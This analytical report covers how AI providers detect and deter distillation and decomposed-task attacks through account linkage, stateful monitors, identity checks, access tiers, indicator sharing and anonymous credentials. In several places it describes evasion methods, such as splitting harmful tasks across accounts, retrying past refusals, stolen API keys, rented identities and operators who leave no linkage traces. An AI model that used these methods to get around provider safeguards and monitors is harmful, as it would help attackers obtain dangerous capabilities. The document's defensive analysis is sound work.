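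If the honest users of a capability keep returning under recognisable accounts while attackers use new ones, an ideal defender can stop every attacker who tries each piece only once by refusing about 0.8% of honest requests. This defence weakens when attackers can retry. At a refusal rate of 1%, attackers who try each piece up to twice succeed 37% of the time, and those who try up to sixteen times succeed 92% of the time.

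Like Khilar's limit, these results depend on how many honest users behave like the attacker. For every piece of every task in the main benchmark, at least ten honest requests ask for the same thing. In a separate test with about one honest request per piece, the best monitor within the limits held attackers to a 40% success rate on the first attempt, though they reached 84% within five attempts. Rare, specialised tasks may therefore be easier to protect than the main results suggest. The benchmark also does not measure how common such attacks are, because public data does not show who combines answers outside the service.

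In the tests reported in *Magnet*, attacks that split a task across separate sessions succeeded only 37% of the time on average.

### Do real operators leave traces anyway?

The proofs assume an operator who never makes a mistake, but the operators that providers have reported made many, such as Alibaba's fixed prompt and the shared payment methods in the DeepSeek campaign. Khilar likewise sees timing detection as mainly useful for catching operators who use common tools with default settings.

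Large campaigns also have more chances to make mistakes. Suppose each account independently has a 1% chance of revealing a link, perhaps because someone reuses a payment card or forgets to switch on a proxy. An operator with 5,000 accounts would make about 50 such mistakes, while one with five would have a 95% chance of making none. These mistakes therefore help a provider much more against distillation than against a short decomposed task.

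*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) gives some experimental evidence that attackers repeat themselves. The researchers built an attack in which one model divided hacking exercises among agents on separate accounts. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught this attack only about a fifth as often as earlier attacks. The researchers' own monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts as they arrive and adds up the suspicion scores in each group. A language model then reviews the groups with the highest totals. This method caught the distributed attacks about 30% earlier.

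They also had a team spend two months trying to defeat the monitor with full knowledge of its design. The team reused variants of the same attacks on different accounts, which helped the monitor catch ordinary jailbreaks as well. However, the main tests had only 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. At a large provider the ratio would be far higher.

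Reported cases are weaker evidence that most operators are careless than they seem, because providers report only the operators they catch. Suppose that 80 of 100 operators are careless and 20 are careful, and that a provider catches 90% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. It would report 73 cases, 72 of them involving careless operators. If half of the operators were careful instead, about 95% of the reported cases would still involve careless ones, so readers of the reports could hardly tell the difference, but the number of undetected operators would rise from 27 to about 52.

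In 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which the attackers had split their intrusions into requests that each looked plausible. In their earlier benchmark paper, Brown and colleagues cite Anthropic's bans in this case as evidence that enforcement against accounts works in practice, but they acknowledge that Anthropic did not say how the activity was distributed across accounts. If the attackers used only a few easily linked accounts, the case provides little evidence about whether enforcement works against operators who avoid such links.

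Campaigns discovered through outside tips would be better evidence, because the provider can check whether its own signals had already linked the accounts. If Anthropic published how many of these cases its systems had missed, outsiders could begin to estimate how many campaigns go undetected, although even outside tips probably expose careless operators more often than careful ones.

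## Making new identities harder to obtain and use

When a provider cannot tell who holds an account, it can still make accounts harder to replace or limit what each one can do. These measures work even against an operator who leaves no linkage signals, because they don't depend on correctly guessing who controls which accounts. They also burden honest customers, who lose money, time or privacy.

### Identity checks

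Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks every user for identification. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a check may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity and safety measures. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. The company Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

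Anthropic reports that it can require identification when its systems detect signs of unauthorised resale or of use from unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and that it bans accounts that fail the check. It has not disclosed what share of users it will check, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

In the earlier example, 50 of 100,000 accounts belong to one campaign. If warning signs appear on 80% of the campaign's accounts and 1% of the rest, checking only suspicious accounts would affect about 1,000 honest customers instead of nearly 100,000, but it would leave ten of the campaign's accounts unchecked. Those ten would tend to be the ones with the fewest usable signals, so checks triggered by suspicion are least likely to reach the accounts that linkage has already missed.

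According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a customer may have to pass an identity check, a business check or both before using some models or features. Customers who are not approved keep the access they already have. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, while Anthropic's page mentions no such limit. A passport used to verify ten Claude accounts would link them better than almost any other signal, but Anthropic promises to use verification data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations. It is unclear whether that allows comparing documents across accounts.

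Checks also shut out some honest people. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes being locked out because their Taiwanese ID card was in Chinese and their account name in English. OpenAI's rules do not allow staff to override a result manually. If a universal check wrongly rejected 1% of honest users, a service with 100 million users would turn away about a million people.

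### Access tiers and limits on new accounts

A provider can require identity checks only for its riskiest capabilities. Anthropic argues that a growing range of biology content is useful to both legitimate researchers and attackers, and that safe access will require evidence about the user's account and institution. Under a trusted-access programme, a verified laboratory could get answers that the provider refuses to give anyone else.

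Such tiers could let a provider stop decomposition attacks while refusing far fewer honest requests. In the benchmark of programming tasks for cyberattacks, stopping every task meant refusing 17.5% of honest requests. If verified customers made 90% of those requests, spread evenly over the tasks, the provider could refuse the pieces only to unverified users and turn away about 1.8% of honest requests. This assumes that no attacker gets verified.

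The strictest tier is a release to selected partners only. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) describes such releases for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos and, initially, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, though it might not recognise one that came through a partner's stolen account. Tighter safeguards can also push an operator elsewhere. Anthropic saw Zhipu employees switch from its Fable model to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

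A provider can restrict new accounts without knowing who holds them. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation, because distillers use such edits to extract the reasoning. A provider could also give new accounts a low request limit that rises as the account ages. An operator can avoid these restrictions by opening accounts months ahead, which costs little if sign-up is free, or by buying old ones.

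### What replacement accounts cost

Suppose an operator needs N accounts at a time, a new account costs c, and each lasts L days before a ban. Replacing them costs

cost per day = N × c / L

Halving an account's lifetime therefore raises the operator's daily spending on accounts as much as doubling the price would. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, with about 3,500 accounts, a lifetime of 30 days would require about 117 new accounts a day, compared with the earlier figure of 42,000 for a lifetime of two hours. Reliable prices for fraudulent accounts are hard to find, but at an illustrative $10 each, the operator would pay about $1,170 a day if accounts lasted 30 days and $420,000 a day if they lasted two hours.

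Solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out, is one component with a published price. Porcelli (2026) notes in *Clear Human Web* that by 2010 people were solving them for as little as $1 per thousand. At that price, adding one to every sign-up would cost this operator $42 a day, and programs can now solve them too.

The burden also depends on how many requests each account carries:

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests per account | Total at $10 per account | Cost per request |
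|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's cleaning program, ten days | 273 | 2,823 | $2,730 | 0.4 cents |
| Alibaba's peak day, if accounts lasted two hours | 42,000 | 71 | $420,000 | 14 cents |
| Moonshot's relay, ten days | 5,380 | 56 | $53,800 | 18 cents |
| Harmful task in five pieces, one account each | 5 | 1 | $50 | $10 |

A higher price per account most affects operators who send little through each account, which are also the ones that volume limits miss. It could seriously hurt a relay that resells access at a discount. But someone who splits a task into five pieces cares about the total price, and $50, or even $500, will hardly deter someone determined to build a weapon.

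If each person can have only one account, the operator may run out of identities before running out of money. At Alibaba's peak scale, banning accounts within two hours would use up 1.26 million identities in a month. The limit also makes a wrongful ban much more serious, because an innocent customer has no second identity to sign up with.

### Stolen keys and rented identities

All of these checks apply when someone opens an account or asks for more access. A thief with a stolen API key avoids them because the key's owner has already passed. Stealing keys can also be cheap. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate in Anthropic's report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched their code for passwords and keys. In the formula, c is then close to zero, and L depends on how soon the owner or provider notices the theft. Stricter sign-up checks may increase the demand for stolen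 keys.

Spending caps limit the losses from a stolen API key. Willison wants providers to offer strict caps, so that an application stops working once it has spent a set amount. With a cap of $50 a day, a thief who used a key for three weeks could spend at most $1,050.

A person who rents out their identity passes the ID check, selfie included, and then hands over the account. The check establishes who opened the account, but not who uses it later. Porcelli gives the example of Idena, which verified people through tests they all took at the same time, but whose users still rented out their keys. A provider could ask for new selfies at random times, which would make renting less convenient but would also interrupt honest customers.

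### Checks by cloud platforms and resellers

A provider can require its authorised cloud platforms and resellers to verify their own customers. It then relies on checks by companies that earn money from each customer they accept. A business can also pass verification without revealing who controls it. The shell company that Anthropic links to MiniMax may well have had a genuine registration number and address, so a reviewer would have needed to find out who owned it.

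American rules on cloud customers mostly concern chips. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that since November 19 a data centre operator may need a licence to start using certain chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote access to such equipment. These rules give cloud companies a reason to find out who their large customers are, but they may not apply to a distiller who buys answers from a hosted model, because the distiller isn't renting chips.

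### Sharing indicators between providers

An operator can split a campaign across providers as well as accounts. Zhipu used another American company's model to solve hacking challenges and Claude mainly to grade the answers, so each company saw only part of the work. If providers shared indicators, such as an address or a prompt pattern tied to abuse, one could start its own investigation from what another had found.

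OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share some information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank quoted by Just Security, lists account details, network origins, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts as useful to share. Hashes let two providers discover that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. This works for a fixed prompt like Alibaba's, but changing one character of the prompt changes the hash.

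The main obstacle the companies cite is antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Smaller developers are not members, according to Just Security. In the same article, people who helped to develop a new antitrust exemption argue for one, but they concede that existing law presumably allows some sharing. A 2015 law already protects companies that exchange information about conventional cyberattacks.

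The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would extend similar protection to AI security risks. It has several limits that matter for linked accounts:

- Its distillation clause covers copying by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, if this seriously threatens national security. A private Chinese company might not qualify, and a provider that has found only a cluster of odd accounts may not know who is behind them. A dating scam would probably not be covered at all.
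- A company that relies on the exemption must prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security.
- The recipient has to use the information for security and have internal controls that limit other uses.
- The protection for sharing does not permit boycotts, so providers could exchange a suspicious address but might break the law by agreeing to refuse the same customer.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to put a narrow antitrust exemption into this year's defence legislation. The politics are harder because the July bill also covers agreements to delay AI releases. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption of that kind as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

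Competition also discourages providers from sharing indicators, which can reveal something about their customers and how they detect abuse. If three providers act on the same wrong indicator, an innocent customer loses all three services, even though the providers never agreed to a boycott. Each recipient should treat a shared indicator as a reason to check its own records, and should delete the indicator after a set time because addresses pass to new users.

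### How anonymous credits work

Some researchers want to make requests harder to link, to protect users' privacy. Someone who asks a model about an illness, a divorce and a tax problem through one account gives the provider a detailed personal profile. Anonymous credentials would let the provider confirm that a user has paid, or is in good standing, without learning which user it is.

One method uses a blind signature, which lets a provider sign a token without seeing it. In the classic version, the provider has a public number p and a secret number s, H is a hash function, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large fixed number.

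1. The user pays. The user's software picks a random token t and a random number r, and sends the provider H(t) × rᵖ. The factor rᵖ hides the token.
2. The provider raises this to the power s and returns it. Because s reverses the effect of p, the result is H(t)ˢ × r.
3. The software divides by r, which leaves H(t)ˢ, a valid signature on a token that the provider has never seen.
4. Later, the software sends the token and signature with a prompt, through a network that hides the user's address. The provider raises the signature to the power p, checks that the result is H(t), and makes sure that nobody has spent the token before.

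The provider knows that it signed the token for a paying customer, but not which one. It can limit usage by signing only a fixed number of tokens per customer each day. LLM-Tor, an open-source project, uses blind signatures in this way and forwards the prompts to public models. To a model's provider, LLM-Tor is another relay, designed so that it cannot tell which customer sent a prompt.

In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin propose a system in which users make a deposit that they can lose. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

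1. The user creates a secret number k, pays a deposit D, and adds a hash of k to a public list.
2. For each request, the user takes the next ticket number i, starting from 0, and proves that their secret belongs to someone on the list and that (i + 1) × C ≤ D + R. Here C is the maximum price of a request and R is the total of past refunds.
3. The software calculates a = H(k, i) from the secret and the ticket, and x from a hash of the prompt. It sends x, the value y = k + a × x, and a hash of a, which is called a nullifier.
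4. The provider rejects a nullifier that it has already seen. Otherwise it answers and refunds the difference between C and the actual price.

The third step penalizes anyone who uses the same ticket for two prompts. Each request reveals one point (x, y) on a straight line, and one point isn't enough to determine the line. A second request with the same ticket reveals another point on that line, so the provider can calculate its intercept, k. With small numbers, the points (2, 13) and (5, 22) give a slope of 3, so k = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Anyone who finds k can claim the deposit.

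*STAR* (2026) applies a related idea to time-based limits. Each user has a fixed number of slots per period, and the service can link two uses only if they occupy the same slot.

### What abuse monitoring loses

Misuse is a matter of judgment, unlike double spending, which is easy to prove mathematically. Crapis and Buterin therefore add a second deposit. If a request breaks the provider's rules, the provider can destroy this deposit but not keep it, so it has no financial reason to invent violations. The public could see how often the provider destroys deposits. Crapis and Buterin don't explain how the system would find the right deposit from a nullifier, which is designed to hide which user it belongs to.

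A provider that accepts anonymous credits can still refuse a harmful request and can compare requests by content, as TwinGate does. It cannot add up small suspicion scores over a user's history, or use a few known accounts to find an operator's others. Every new conversation effectively comes from an unlinkable identity, so the results on decomposition attacks apply to honest and hostile users alike. A limit of 100 requests a day would not hinder a task that needs only five requests. An operator who wanted 3 million answers a day would need 30,000 credentials. That is a serious obstacle if each credential requires a different person, but not if each requires only a deposit that the operator will spend on requests anyway.

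The anonymity is also weaker in practice than in theory. In a reply to the proposal, a former Hugging Face engineer argued that refund sizes, answer lengths and response times could link a user's requests. He suggested using a few fixed price classes, which would hide most of these signals but raise costs by an estimated 20–40%. Even then, a user's writing style may remain recognisable. A provider could use the same traces to find abusers, but doing so would undermine the privacy it had promised all users.

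### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes that an issuer give each person at most one anonymous credential, which proves only that the holder is a person. Porcelli describes how this could work with the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents. A person would show their official identity data once to an issuer, receive a limited number of blind-signed tokens, and spend one at each website. The limit on tokens is not yet reliable because it depends on wallets allowing each person only one pseudonym at the issuer.

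Porcelli's ideal version replaces the tokens with a separate pseudonym for each person at each site, which lasts for a set time. If it lasted a year, a model provider could keep a history for each pseudonym and ban the pseudonym without learning the person's name or following them to other sites. That would preserve much of what history-based monitors need, although the provider could still build a profile of the pseudonym.

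The technology for this version is not ready, and Anthropic and OpenAI currently reject digital IDs. People could still rent out their pseudonyms, but each person would have only one per provider.
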